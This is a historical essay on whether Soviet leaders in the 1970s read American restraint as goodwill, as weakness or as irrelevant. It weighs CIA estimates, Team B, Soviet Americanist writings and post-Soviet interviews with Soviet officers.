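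A secret message is harder to dismiss as politeness than a public one. During the Watergate scandal, Brezhnev told Dobrynin, his ambassador, to see Nixon alone and offer support. The Moscow Times, in *Brezhnev told Nixon he knew he would not "crack under the pressure"*, quotes Dobrynin's account. Dobrynin told Nixon that some people, "not only in the United States", expected him to crack, and that Moscow was pleased he did not intend to give them the satisfaction. Nixon replied that Brezhnev was perhaps the only foreign leader, allies included, who had found "simple human words" to lift his spirits. A leader who saw Nixon only as a cornered opponent might have used the moment to demand more concessions, though Brezhnev also had selfish reasons to want Nixon to stay in office.

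American intelligence analysts thought those reasons were strong. The CIA's *Detente* (1974), a memorandum written that April, judged that Brezhnev's political fortunes were tied to détente. In a speech at Alma-Ata in March, he had told doubters that he had foreseen the current difficulties, and the analysts thought he sounded defensive. If they were right about his stake, his professions of trust are harder to interpret. He would hardly have risked so much on the Americans if he thought them dishonest, but once he had, he could not easily admit that they had disappointed him.

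### What the 1972 summit gave him

Besides SALT I, Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles of Mutual Relations, a short declaration that limited no weapons. In it, both governments agreed that there was no alternative to peaceful coexistence in the nuclear age, and that their relations should rest on sovereignty, equality, mutual advantage and non-interference in internal affairs. American officials could regard the declaration as harmless language. *Soviet Perceptions of the United States* (Schwartz, 1980) reports that Arbatov, the director of the USA Institute, gave it "the highest degree of significance".

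Arbatov's explanation was that many Americans had long treated the Soviet state as "a kind of illegitimate child of history" that would sooner or later disappear. The United States had sent troops to Russia after the First World War, refused to recognise the Soviet government for sixteen years, and in the 1950s proclaimed the "rollback" of communism. Now an American president had accepted in writing that the two countries were equals. Vladimir Lukin, the institute's China specialist, added with some pride that Washington put relations with Moscow ahead of relations with Beijing.

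Recognition could change how Soviet leaders interpreted American restraint, although it was not itself restraint, since the United States gave up no weapon by granting it. An arms limit would look like a pause or a trick to Soviet leaders who believed that Washington wanted to destroy their state, but if they believed that Washington had accepted their state as permanent, they could see the limit as an attempt to make the rivalry safer.

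The ABM Treaty gave Soviet leaders better evidence of goodwill, because in signing it the United States left its cities open to retaliation, which made an American first strike much less attractive. A missile defence that could not stop a full Soviet attack might still stop a weak one. With such a defence, an American government could hope to destroy most Soviet missiles on the ground and shoot down the few that survived. Trofimenko, of the USA Institute, similarly argued that the limits helped remove each side's fear of a preventive strike. He also quoted Nixon's statement that American forces should give Moscow no grounds to think that the United States meant to disarm it.

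This makes the treaty the best candidate for a costly signal among the American acts, but how much the Americans gave up depends on whether the defences would have worked. Both sides had doubts about that, and a hostile planner who expected the defences to fail would lose little by giving them up. The CIA analysts supposed that Soviet supporters of arms control liked the treaty because it stopped the Americans in a field where the United States had a commanding lead. That is a reason to sign regardless of what one thinks of American intentions. But the more the Soviet leaders believed in that lead, the more impressed they should have been when the Americans gave it up.

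Some American observers thought the goodwill reading was too generous to Moscow. In *The Global Strategic Perspective from Moscow*, Wolfe (1973) interpreted Soviet interest in détente as an intention to exploit new opportunities, consolidate old positions and ease difficulties at home. He asked whether the United States had calmed Soviet fears about Safeguard while leaving the Soviet Union room to expand its missile force. But Soviet leaders could have meant to exploit détente even if they believed the United States meant well, so Wolfe's suspicion about their aims does not settle what they thought of American aims.

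### The American "realists"

To learn what Soviet experts thought drove American foreign policy, Schwartz read books published by the USA Institute and issues of its monthly journal from 1970 to 1976. The State Department and the United States Information Agency funded his work. He did not study statements by Soviet leaders or by the foreign and defence ministries. He also warned that his most interesting quotations were "isolated nuggets buried in a vast field of orthodox Party formulations", and that collecting them gave them a coherence they seldom had in the original. So his study cannot show how many specialists thought this way or whether Brezhnev did.

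The specialists credited their distinction between realists and militarists to Lenin, who told Soviet diplomats in 1922 that the difference between militarist and pacifist capitalists was slight in theory but "terribly, terribly important" in practice. Under Stalin, Soviet writers dismissed such differences as a game to extract concessions. Khrushchev's officials revived the idea, and by the mid-1970s the institute's list of realists included the president, much of the Senate and companies that wanted Soviet trade. The militarists were arms manufacturers, Pentagon chiefs, hostile émigré groups and people whose careers depended on the Cold War. Arbatov cautioned that most politicians had both tendencies, in different proportions.

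Nixon's anti-communist record made him an unlikely realist. But Arbatov found some logic in an argument he had heard in the United States, that conservatives could go further towards Moscow because nobody would accuse them of being soft on communism. He told colleagues about it in November 1970.

Arbatov and his colleagues also believed that Soviet conduct could help the realists. International tension gave the American military and its suppliers money, influence and an enemy to point to. When tension fell, voters asked why the budgets were so large, and companies that traded with the Soviet Union had a reason to keep relations good. Trofimenko wrote that when one side adopted a friendly policy, the public on the other side became more willing to support one in return. In 1973 Arbatov observed that power alone did not guarantee peace, because a build-up by one side could provoke one by the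 other.

This went well beyond the claim that Soviet strength had forced the United States to behave. If friendliness could strengthen the realists, American intentions could change, and Moscow had a reason to respond to restraint with restraint. But Arbatov still thought the realists would keep their influence only while the Soviet Union kept nuclear parity.

None of these writers could simply attribute American policy to goodwill. Party doctrine held that imperialism was hostile by nature, and a specialist who suggested otherwise risked a charge of "revisionism". Arbatov stated that an analyst could not begin by asking whether imperialist policy was "friendly" or "hostile", since it would always be anti-socialist. Schwartz concludes that Soviet authors had to present American moderation as a result of necessity, whatever they privately believed. One of them came close to the forbidden claim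 in 1973, when he wrote that the American commitment to détente was "not simply" a matter of the administration's goodwill but also of objective conditions. He thereby conceded that goodwill played a part. The taboo explains why there is so little evidence of a goodwill reading in print, but it is not evidence that anyone held that reading.

In *Soviet perceptions of U.S. "position of strength" diplomacy in the 1970s*, William Husband (1978) surveyed a wider range of Soviet scholarship from 1970 onward, including journals of history, economics and international affairs as well as the institute's monthly. He found that every writer accepted the claimed shift of 1969–1970 and agreed that the United States could no longer rely on "positions of strength", meaning diplomacy backed by military superiority. But they disagreed about what Washington would do next: most expected it to try to recover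 its old position, while a significant minority thought the time was right for deeper cooperation. Husband judged the prospects for cooperation worse when he wrote than in 1972–1975, but still found that Soviet writing had softened on the subject since 1970.

The disagreement is informative because Soviet scholarship assumed that any situation had one correct interpretation. Individual writers are harder to sort into the two camps. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected to the United States, published articles that called for disarmament but also warned of American aggression. Husband chose not to discount these articles despite the defection, because other Soviet writers were just as ambivalent.

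The majority that Husband found thought the Americans were showing restraint because they had to, not out of goodwill, and would stop when they could. The minority came closer to seeing goodwill, and it may have had disproportionate influence. The National Security Archive reports that in 1972 Brezhnev consulted Arbatov, the economist Nikolai Inozemtsev, the commentator Alexander Bovin and Chernyaev, all sympathetic to détente. For a few years, then, Brezhnev was listening to the advisers most likely to tell him that American realists existed and deserved his help.

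### Restraint, or one president

If Soviet confidence rested on American restraint, it should have risen and fallen with that restraint. The table compares the judgements Schwartz collected, most of them Arbatov's, with what the United States was doing at the time.

| When | Judgement in Soviet print | American conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Moderates were gaining, but this settled nothing | Invasion of Cambodia; show of force during Jordan's civil war |
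| 1972 | Moderates were "still far from having become predominant" | SALT I, the ABM Treaty and the Basic Principles |
| 1973 | Realism was spreading to a significant part of the leadership | Last troops leave Vietnam; second summit |
| 1974 | The enemies of détente had lost strength | Third summit; Nixon resigns in August |
| Early 1975 | Their attacks resembled "rearguard skirmishes" | Congress's conditions on Soviet trade become law |
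| 1975–1976 | The right had gone on the offensive | Safeguard closes; Congress bans covert aid in Angola; defence spending reaches its low |

The two columns move together until 1974, but in 1975 and 1976 the specialists became more pessimistic even though the United States continued to hold back. This restraint did not restore their confidence, although they noticed at least some of it. One of them praised the vote on Angola as "a decisive attempt" to reject military intervention.

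Other American conduct was getting worse from Moscow's standpoint, which makes the test harder to interpret. James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, had discussed the possible use of tactical nuclear weapons. In May 1975 American forces attacked in Cambodia to recover a captured merchant ship, the *Mayaguez*. Gerald Ford, under pressure from Ronald Reagan in the Republican primaries, stopped using the word "détente". Even so, Soviet writers in these years complained mostly about tone, trade and political trends in Washington, and little about the size of American forces.

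Trofimenko's change of mind is the most striking. In February 1975 he praised the 1973 agreement on preventing nuclear war as evidence of a fundamental change in American thinking. By late 1976 he was writing that the United States had "demonstrated restraint only where it must", as in Indochina. He had reconsidered the motives for a withdrawal that had ended more than three years earlier, and no new discovery about Vietnam explains why.

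Congress's conditions on trade help explain the disappointment. In October 1972 the Nixon administration had agreed to give Soviet goods most-favoured-nation status, the tariff treatment that most American trading partners received. Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik then proposed an amendment, mainly with Soviet Jews in mind, that denied this status to communist countries that restricted emigration. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *Summit II, 1973* records Brezhnev's disappointment at the lack of progress when he visited. Soviet diplomats lobbied on Capitol Hill against the amendment in 1974, but Congress passed it that December. Ford signed it into law in January 1975, and Moscow renounced the trade agreement the same month.

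Even if Soviet leaders did not think Nixon had deceived them, they could conclude from the amendment that his promises did not bind Congress and that Americans still felt entitled to set conditions on how the Soviet Union treated its own citizens. The amendment therefore damaged the two things Brezhnev had valued most, a reliable partner and equal status. In April 1974, while the outcome was still open, the CIA analysts thought that supporters of détente in Moscow were probably telling colleagues that the administration and American business would find a way around Congress. The analysts supposed that opponents of détente were citing the amendment as proof of American bad faith, and by January 1975 the supporters had lost the argument.

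Nixon, Brezhnev's partner in détente, had already resigned. The institute's writers understood Watergate poorly because they assumed that American newspapers served the owners of big business, and they could not imagine the press attacking a president on its own initiative. One of them described the film *All the President's Men* as a "salvo" against détente. If Brezhnev saw Watergate similarly, he would have concluded that the enemies of détente had brought down its chief American supporter.

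The resignation did not end Soviet optimism at once. Schwartz dates the disenchantment from August 1974, but several of the most hopeful passages he quotes were published in January and February 1975. Slow publication may explain some of that. The specialists may also have expected Ford and Henry Kissinger, who stayed on as secretary of state, to continue Nixon's policy, and lost heart only when the trade agreement collapsed and the election campaign began. In either case, they were judging whether particular people could still carry out that policy. Brezhnev similarly seems to have believed in Nixon's goodwill, which did not require him to believe that restraint was a lasting American habit.

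### Whether either side returned the trust

Defenders of the goodwill reading can reply that Soviet trust was real and that the Americans never returned it. Brezhnev overrode Suslov to go to Washington and sent Nixon private encouragement at his lowest point, but the United States passed a trade law that singled out the Soviet Union. According to the CIA memorandum, sceptics in Moscow could also point to American moves in the Middle East made without consulting the Soviets, and to the 1973 overthrow of Salvador Allende, Chile's Marxist president. The United States also kept building MIRVs and Trident. On this account, the Soviets later hardened because their trust had been disappointed, so the hardening does not show that they had never believed in American goodwill.

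The reply fits the timing, but it is hard to test against Soviet policy after 1975, because a disappointed leader might well have acted like one who had never trusted the Americans. The years from 1972 to 1974 are more useful because they show what Moscow was prepared to do while trust was high.

Moscow made concessions in Europe and on some domestic matters. During the talks that led to the Helsinki agreement of 1975, party officials warned that clauses on human rights and the free movement of people would give dissidents and Western governments something to use against the Soviet state. According to the National Security Archive summary of the diary, Brezhnev's commitment to détente prevailed over these warnings, which proved well founded. Stackhouse counts a large increase in Jewish emigration among the successes of the period before 1975. He attributes such progress largely to the trust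 that Dobrynin and Kissinger built in their private channel.

The Basic Principles help explain why Moscow left the developing world out of the bargain. Both governments promised in them to exercise restraint and not to seek unilateral advantage at the other's expense. But they also based their relations on "peaceful coexistence", which a 1971 Soviet diplomatic dictionary defined as leaving the revolutionary struggle unaffected. A Soviet official could sign the declaration in good faith, believe that Nixon had done the same, and still think that arming a liberation movement broke no promise. The Soviet leaders also had little reason to read the text more strictly, because helping such movements was part of their claim to lead world communism.

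The specialists at the USA Institute did argue that frightening behaviour by the Soviet Union would strengthen the American militarists. Arbatov, writing with his son, warned that Schlesinger's nuclear doctrines might be meant to provoke Moscow into military measures that the Pentagon could then use to justify new weapons. Schwartz thought Arbatov's colleagues were probably urging the leadership to be cautious for this reason. If so, they were advising restraint to influence the debate in Washington, not because they thought the Soviet Union owed it in return for American goodwill.

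## The case that Moscow saw weakness

Many American critics of détente thought Soviet leaders had concluded from American restraint that the United States would probably not stop them. Melvin Laird, Nixon's first defence secretary, gave a popular version of this view in *Reader's Digest* in July 1975. The CIA's *Reply to Senator Percy* (1978) includes his article. Laird wrote that in six years the United States had cut its armed forces by 1.4 million people and its military spending by 34 per cent after inflation, and that these "disarmament overtures" had led the Soviet Union to increase its own military spending.

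Much of that cut came from the end of the Vietnam War, as Laird must have known, since he had run the Pentagon for most of the period. The fact that Soviet spending rose while American spending fell also does not show that one caused the other. To show that, the critics needed to explain how American restraint led Soviet leaders to act.

### Team B, Nitze and Gelman

In *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986), Richard Pipes recalls that George Bush, then CIA director, commissioned outsiders to assess the Soviet threat independently. Pipes led the panel on Soviet objectives, known as Team B, which reported in December 1976. The CIA's *Recommendations of Team 'B'* lists Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate SALT I, and Paul Wolfowitz among the panel's advisers.

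The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* explains that the organisers wanted to find out whether the data could reasonably support a more threatening view of Soviet intentions than the official one, and deliberately chose panel members who already held such a view. The Senate Intelligence Committee later complained that the panel reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion" and spent much of its effort criticising old estimates.

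Team B's main charge was that CIA analysts engaged in "mirror-imaging", assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans did. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which is sympathetic to the panel, argues that American analysts still make this mistake. Mirror-imaging could distort a judgement about restraint. An American who stopped adding missiles because he thought he had enough might expect a Soviet leader to see the decision as reasonable and stop too. Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), described leaders who thought offensively and might expect to have enough military superiority within ten years to pursue their "hegemonial objectives" much more aggressively.

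The panel described the Soviet build-up as "not moderated either by the West's self-imposed restraints" or by SALT. This is a weaker claim than Laird's, and it fits the view that American restraint was irrelevant to Moscow as well as the view that Moscow saw it as weakness. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* cites the historian Anne Cahn's point that the growth of Soviet military spending began to slow at about the time Team B was writing. Cahn had the benefit of hindsight, but the panel may have been wrong about the trend as well as its cause.

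Nitze resigned from the SALT delegation in 1974, and in January 1976 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Moscow was using the agreements to pursue a nuclear force that could, in theory, win a war. He did not think the Soviet leaders wanted to fight one. In a 1956 article he had compared nuclear weapons to queens in chess, which may never move but still determine whether a player can safely advance a pawn elsewhere on the board. By this reasoning, if America let its nuclear position slip, it would be more afraid of escalation and less likely to resist a Soviet move in Africa or the Middle East.

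In *The Brezhnev Politburo and the Decline of Détente* (1984), former CIA analyst Harry Gelman described a leadership that saw no contradiction between bargaining with Washington and taking advantage of it wherever the risk was acceptable. Vietnam and the new assertiveness of Congress made the risk look acceptable in more places. Gelman attributed Soviet behavior to habitual opportunism, which did not require a timetable for world domination.

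### How one retreat could make the next move cheaper

All these writers relied on some version of the same mechanism, in which an American withdrawal lowers the expected cost of the next Soviet move. Suppose Moscow gains G from a move that nobody opposes and loses C if the United States resists, and that it puts the probability of resistance at p. The expected value of the move is then:

(1 − p) × G − p × C

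The move is worth making when p is less than G / (G + C). If the loss from being resisted is four times the gain from success, the threshold is 0.2.

Suppose a Soviet leader cannot tell whether he faces a resolute America, which would resist half the time, or an inhibited one, which would resist one time in ten. He first thinks the two equally likely, so p is 0.3 and the move is not worth making. If he then sees the United States hold back somewhere, Bayes' rule lowers p to about 0.24. If he sees it hold back again, p falls to about 0.19, and the move becomes just worth making. These numbers are invented to illustrate how seeing the United States hold back twice could tempt a cautious leader whose aims had not changed.

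The calculation assumes, as Henry Kissinger did, that American behaviour in one place is evidence about American behaviour in another. In January 1976, after Congress had stopped the covert aid to Angola, he told a Senate subcommittee that governments elsewhere would draw conclusions about their own security if they saw the United States waver there. On this theory, often called the indivisibility of credibility, the effect on other governments mattered far more than anything at stake in Angola itself. Kissinger had also promised, in a speech in October 1973, that the United States would react if anyone used détente "as a cover to exacerbate conflicts in international trouble spots" (quoted in Baroch 1978, *Soviet Style Detente*). After the vote on Angola, a Soviet official had good reason to doubt that promise.

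Kissinger disagreed with the critics about détente itself. In *The Detente Dilemma* (1982), an extract from his memoirs, he complained that people had urged détente on the Nixon administration, hailed it as a turning point and later blamed it for the country's troubles. He thought détente required an American government that could reward Soviet restraint and punish its absence, and that Congress had taken away much of that ability.

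His theory has an obvious gap. Soviet leaders could have thought that the United States would fight for Berlin but not for Luanda, because it cared much more about Berlin. In that case the vote on Angola would lower their estimate of p for Ethiopia, perhaps, and leave it unchanged for Germany. (The political scientist Ted Hopf later tested the theory against what Soviet leaders and experts wrote.)

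### What Soviet leaders said in public

Holders of this view relied heavily on Soviet claims about the "general crisis of capitalism". Soviet textbooks dated the three stages of this crisis from the First World War, the Second World War and the mid-1950s. As Deane notes, Brezhnev told the Party Congress of 1971 that the crisis "continues to deepen". But the first stage began half a century before the American restraint of the 1970s, and Brezhnev spoke before SALT I and the retreat from Angola. Soviet leaders therefore did not derive the theory from American restraint, though they could have interpreted that restraint to fit it.

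Brezhnev's report to the Party Congress of February 1976 is better evidence, because it came only two months after the Senate's vote on Angola. He told the delegates that recent events had confirmed capitalism was "a society devoid of a future". He also said détente could not abolish the laws of the class struggle, and that the Soviet Union made no secret of seeing détente as a way to create better conditions for building socialism and communism. Baroch took this as confirmation that Moscow was using détente to wage a global campaign against the West.

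The rest of the speech is less confident. Just before saying that capitalism had no future, Brezhnev said that communists did not predict its automatic collapse and that it still had considerable reserves. He also recalled a Soviet offer to ban the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber along with similar Soviet weapons, and regretted that the Americans had not accepted it. He would have had little reason to bargain over the American weapons if he had thought the United States too weak to build them.

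The claim that supporting liberation movements had become safer is harder to find in Soviet sources than one might expect. Deane reported in 1976 that the Soviet Union was extending more help to such movements "with decreasing likelihood of Western retaliation", but the phrase is his own, not a quotation from a Soviet source. The closest statement he quotes came from Boris Ponomarev of the International Department, who wrote in January 1975 that the resources of the "imperialist and reactionary forces" would diminish as the influence of socialism grew. This implies that the West would become less able to retaliate, but it is not a prediction about whether Washington would respond to any particular move.

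In a June 1978 statement on Africa, which Baroch quotes, the Soviet government promised "all conceivable support" to national liberation struggles "irrespective of detente". It was asserting a right to help that Moscow had already claimed when the United States was much stronger, and it did not say that helping had become less dangerous.

In 1975 Arbatov and the journalist Georgi Zhukov handed Senator Charles Percy a reply to Laird. They argued that the South Vietnamese government had "rotted to the core" and could rely only on an American army of half a million men, so it could not last long once that army left. They therefore accepted that the American withdrawal had been decisive, although they blamed the defeat on the regime's corruption and denied that Soviet tanks had caused it. They also insisted that détente had benefited both countries, but they may have said this out of politeness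 to an American senator.

### The intelligence estimate of 1978

American intelligence agencies stated this view most carefully in May 1978, in the CIA's *Soviet Goals and Expectations in the Global Power Arena* (1978), a National Intelligence Estimate meant to express their joint judgement. It concluded that Soviet leaders saw détente as a way to manage change in the world so as to control costs and risks, while limiting Soviet efforts to exploit new opportunities as little as possible. The leaders did consider the danger that their conduct would wreck détente, particularly where important American interests were at stake. But this had not made them less willing to compete in places like Africa, where they might think American interests were smaller or American policy was "more hamstrung by domestic political constraints".

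This estimate supports a limited form of the weakness reading. The agencies said Moscow distinguished between regions, which does not support Kissinger's claim that credibility lost in one place is lost everywhere. They gave two explanations for Soviet boldness in Africa, that Washington could not act and that it did not much care, and only the first is a judgement of weakness.

The estimate also suggests that Soviet leaders had noticed American restraint long before Vietnam. When the United States was far stronger, they found it much less ready to use its power against them than they thought its strength allowed or its "imperialist aggressiveness" required. They attributed this to "progressive forces" or "sober realists" in the West. According to the estimate, they concluded that they could limit how hard the Americans competed if they avoided blatant provocation and handled diplomacy well.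 They had also learned that domestic politics kept Washington from turning its enormous potential into military power, and they faced little such pressure themselves.

On that account, Soviet leaders could expect American inaction without believing that America was in decline. They could attribute the inaction to people in Washington who wanted peace, and still take advantage of it. The mechanism that Pipes and Gelman proposed requires only that Soviet leaders had a low estimate of p, which they could reach by believing in American goodwill as easily as by believing in American weakness.

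Only the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research formally dissented. It thought the estimate exaggerated how strong Soviet leaders felt and gave too little weight to politics and economics. The bureau believed they were less sure of their superiority in Europe and more afraid of a Western attack than the estimate claimed, so they were modernising tanks and aircraft to repair weaknesses. It doubted that they felt better able than fifteen years earlier to respond to a crisis elsewhere by threatening Europe. It also pointed out that any country in arms control talks would have the motives the estimate attributed to the Soviets, such as accepting small limits on itself in exchange for large limits on its rival.

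The dissent did not dispute the passage about Africa, but that is weak evidence of agreement. The agencies had agreed to reserve dissents for disagreements with the paper's main thrust, and according to the preface, several of them differed on emphasis and secondary points. The estimate also says that American intelligence penetrated the Soviet leaders' deliberations "with extreme rarity", so its account of their thinking was largely inferred from what they did and published.

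### The alleged speech in Prague

A speech attributed to Brezhnev in 1973 seemed to make such inference unnecessary. He supposedly told other communist leaders in Prague that détente was a way to gain the upper hand by about 1985. The story became public on 17 September 1973, when John Finney reported in the *New York Times* that Washington had heard of the speech. According to Baroch, British intelligence had obtained a transcript and passed it to the United States, where officials in the Defense and State Departments summarised it. According to their summary, the Soviet Union would seek agreements with the West for about fifteen years while building up its economy and armed forces. By about the mid-1980s, it would be strong enough to do without agreements and deal with the West from "an independent superior position".

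In February 1977, after the argument over Team B had revived interest in the story, William Beecher described in the *Washington Star* a plan to shift the correlation of forces decisively by 1985, and reported that Kissinger had scoffed at the idea. An unnamed source told Beecher that the report had been as welcome to Kissinger as "a dose of chicken pox", and suspected that it would have received more credence if it had suited his policy.

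The two articles do not corroborate each other, because both go back to the same intelligence report. Baroch quotes the officials' summary, so his readers were several steps away from anything Brezhnev said. The dates are also imprecise, since fifteen years from 1973 would be 1988.

The setting is also uncertain. The Warsaw Pact's leaders held formal meetings in Prague in January 1972 and in Warsaw in April 1974, and the bloc's party leaders met in the Crimea in the summer of 1973. Brezhnev visited Prague in February 1973 and could have spoken to other leaders there, but that visit was not the summit Baroch describes.

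The British government was also promoting a sceptical view of détente at the time. Writing in London five days before Finney's article appeared, the journalist Robert Kleiman reported in *Which Brezhnev D'Ya Read?* (1973) that correspondents at the force-reduction talks in Vienna who asked about the British position could get a free study of Soviet subversion. The government that supplied the report therefore wanted its allies to be wary of Brezhnev, though this does not mean that British intelligence invented the speech.

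Another account of Soviet plans, with a similar timescale, was circulating in Moscow that month. Kleiman attributes it to Helmut Sonnenfeldt, Kissinger's chief Soviet expert, in *The Durability of Détente* (1973). According to this account, Brezhnev and his allies decided early in 1971 that their foreign policy would give priority to acquiring American technology for the next five to fifteen years, because the Soviet economy was in serious trouble. If Brezhnev did mention a period of about fifteen years to his allies, he may have meant something closer to this than to a plan for supremacy.

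The speech remains unproven. A copy from an archive in Prague, Warsaw or East Berlin could settle the matter, and a speech to several allied leaders should have left records in more than one capital. The accounts by Finney, Beecher and Baroch include no such document, and all three date from years when the archives were closed.

Even a genuine transcript would be poor evidence that Moscow saw weakness. According to the officials' summary, Brezhnev expected the Soviet Union to depend on agreements for another decade or more because it was not yet strong enough to do without them, which suggests he saw the United States as a powerful rival. He was also reassuring allies who may have feared that he had gone too far with Nixon. Suslov and others in Moscow had the same worry that year.

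### Doctrine, audience and risk

Critics of the view that Moscow saw weakness argue that Soviet leaders used triumphal language because of doctrine and their audience. Brezhnev could not tell a Party Congress that capitalism was recovering. In June 1972, four weeks after signing the Basic Principles with Nixon, he welcomed Fidel Castro to Moscow by saying that the ideological struggle would become "increasingly more acute" (quoted by Kleiman). Castro had reason to worry about Soviet friendship with Washington and would have wanted to hear this. Even Pipes, in his paper with Zuehlke, treated the claim of a worldwide shift towards socialism as more a matter of faith than an assessment.

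Defenders of this view can reply that if Brezhnev told Castro what Castro wanted to hear, he may have done the same with Nixon, so a historian who discounts his talk of struggle has to discount his talk of friendship too. This is fair, but it only weakens the evidence for both readings.

A better reply is that Soviet leaders could assess risk without relying on doctrine. Doctrine required them to say that capitalism would eventually lose, but they could not use it to predict whether an American president would respond if they sent weapons to Angola that winter. For that they needed practical judgements about Congress, public opinion and the memory of Vietnam, which they could make without believing in the general crisis of capitalism. Gelman's argument is strong for this reason, and it would hold even if every triumphal sentence in Brezhnev's speeches were ritual.

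But judgements of this kind rarely appear in speeches. Some evidence comes from interviews that Soviet officials gave on camera after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The Bizarre Secrets of a Lost Empire*, a press article about the interviews, quotes a remark about the Americans: "beaten there, humiliated. It's now our turn." This is much closer to the evidence Gelman needed than anything in the congress report, but it is a recollection for television and doesn't show that this mood led to any decision.

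If Soviet leaders did reason this way, they probably thought the United States was only temporarily inhibited. Some of their own specialists warned against writing it off. The CIA's 1978 estimate put an American return to a "cold war" posture first among the sudden changes that Soviet leaders could imagine and would find hardest to manage, ahead of US-Chinese military cooperation. They would hardly have feared such a return if they had thought American power was gone for good.

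## The case that restraint made no difference

There are two arguments that Soviet policy would have been the same without American restraint. The first is that Soviet officers did not believe in the restraint and planned against what the United States was able to do, assuming it was hostile. The second is that Soviet industry went on producing missiles to keep its factories and design bureaus busy. More convincing restraint might have won over a suspicious general, but it would not have stopped missile production in Dnepropetrovsk.

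### The BDM interviews

Most of the evidence for both arguments comes from *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study that BDM prepared for the Pentagon. Its second volume contains records of interviews with 22 Soviet and seven American officials and analysts. John Hines, the senior author, had commanded an American army company in Germany and later analysed Soviet forces for the government. He also turned the research into a doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995), which explains how he worked. He began the Soviet interviews in 1990, mostly in Moscow, after failing to get into the archives, where documents later than 1963 were almost impossible to obtain.

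His 22 witnesses were generals from the General Staff and the Strategic Rocket Forces, military analysts, missile specialists, industrial managers and party officials who supervised the arms industry. None of the 22 had belonged to Brezhnev's Politburo. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the most senior, ran the General Staff from 1984 and killed himself six months after his second interview. General Andrian Danilevich, the most forthcoming, served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the writing of its secret three-volume work on strategy.

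Hines tried to ask everyone the same questions, interview people alone and return to the best informed over several years. But many witnesses disliked tape recorders, and some wanted colleagues in the room. The record is therefore a mix of tape transcripts, notes and summaries from memory. The interviewers also sometimes made provocative statements to get a reluctant witness to talk. Danilevich's main interviews were taped and transcribed, but the quotations below from other witnesses come from interviewers' notes.

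### What the officers counted

According to Hines, "virtually all" the interviewees said they had believed the United States was preparing a first strike, although Washington had repeatedly described its strategy as deterrence. They pointed to accurate multiple warheads, tactical nuclear weapons in Europe and the American refusal to promise not to use nuclear weapons first. They also mentioned the Pershing II missiles of the early 1980s, which could have hit Soviet command posts with very little warning.

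The Soviet high command took even the design of American missile silos as a sign that the Americans intended to fire first. Satellite photographs showed silos with relatively poor overhead protection, grouped close to each other and to their launch control centre. Missiles meant for retaliation have to survive an enemy attack, and these looked unlikely to. Burr and Savranskaya attribute this point to Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Central Committee's defence-industry department, and Vitalii Tsygichko, who modelled a European war for military intelligence. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, likewise told Hines and colleagues that he and those he worked with assumed American missiles had less protection "because they were meant to be first strike weapons".

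By this logic, the United States looked more aggressive when it spent less on hardening its silos. An innocent explanation was that it kept many of its warheads on submarines and could retaliate even if it lost the silos. Soviet planners knew about those submarines, and Danilevich himself said they carried 60 per cent of American nuclear potential.

Danilevich also disputed the facts behind the inference. He told Hines and colleagues that when Soviet silos could withstand a pressure of 2 kilograms per square centimetre, the Americans were already building for 21, and that Soviet intelligence later reported plans for 300 and even 1,000. Three days earlier, he had listed silo protection among the Soviet Union's advantages. He may have been describing different years, since he also said that the Soviet Union caught up. But whenever the General Staff thought American silos were stronger, it could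 not have inferred from weak silos that the Americans planned a first strike. Some officers probably drew that inference at some point, to confirm a fear they already had.

The way Soviet strategists measured nuclear strength also made the American ceiling on launchers easy to ignore. They estimated a side's nuclear power from the explosive yield, number and accuracy of its weapons, and gave accuracy particular weight. In the formula that Western analysts used for attacks on hardened targets, a warhead's effectiveness rises with the inverse square of its average miss, so cutting the miss by about 42 per cent triples the effect without adding a missile. The United States still had 1,054 launchers in the early 1980s, but Kataev told Hines that, by Soviet estimates, greater accuracy and other improvements had by then tripled the effective power of the American arsenal.

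Soviet analysts also counted weapons that the United States had not built. Sergei Blagovolin, an economist at a Moscow research institute, told Hines and colleagues about a project he had joined in about 1971. It concluded that within months of starting to mobilise, American industry could be producing 50 nuclear submarines and 50,000 tanks a year. According to Blagovolin, officials used this estimate in the 1970s and 1980s to justify building up Soviet forces. Because the estimate treated unused American capacity as part of the threat, Congress could cut the Pentagon's budget every year without changing the result.

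Some Soviet military planners may even have regretted the American withdrawal from Vietnam, whatever the Politburo thought of it. In December 1990 Danilevich said that the Soviet military had been extremely pleased to see the United States tied up there, because the war diverted American money and forces from places where they threatened the Soviet Union more directly.

Carter's cancellation of the B-1 has a similar problem, because he chose cruise missiles instead. Danilevich recalled that the Soviet Union had no means of detecting cruise missiles. The General Staff worried most about those based on land and at sea, whereas Carter's were to be carried by bombers. Still, a Soviet officer could hardly have felt safer because the Americans had given up a bomber for cruise missiles.

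### Fear of an attack, or planning for one

Some witnesses were still angry about American intentions after the Cold War. In September 1993 Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, insisted to his American interviewer that the United States had planned to strike first in a crisis to limit the damage to itself. If the interviewer denied it, he said, "either you're ignorant about your own posture or you're lying to me". According to Hines and colleagues, the interviewer conceded that the United States had certainly analysed the advantages of striking first.

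Surikov had some basis for believing that the Americans planned to pre-empt. Burr and Savranskaya note that American nuclear war plans consistently included an option to strike first on warning of a Soviet attack. Surikov said the Soviet posture was also pre-emption, because knowledgeable people doubted that Soviet missiles and communications would survive an American strike well enough to retaliate.

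Korobushin said "We were very afraid of the Americans" and offered the Soviet command system as proof. By the mid-1970s, Soviet missiles could launch before an American strike landed, and an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. He asked why else the Soviets would have needed missiles that could be ready in 60 seconds. The expense suggests that somebody took the danger seriously, but a government may also pay for protection against an attack it doesn't expect.

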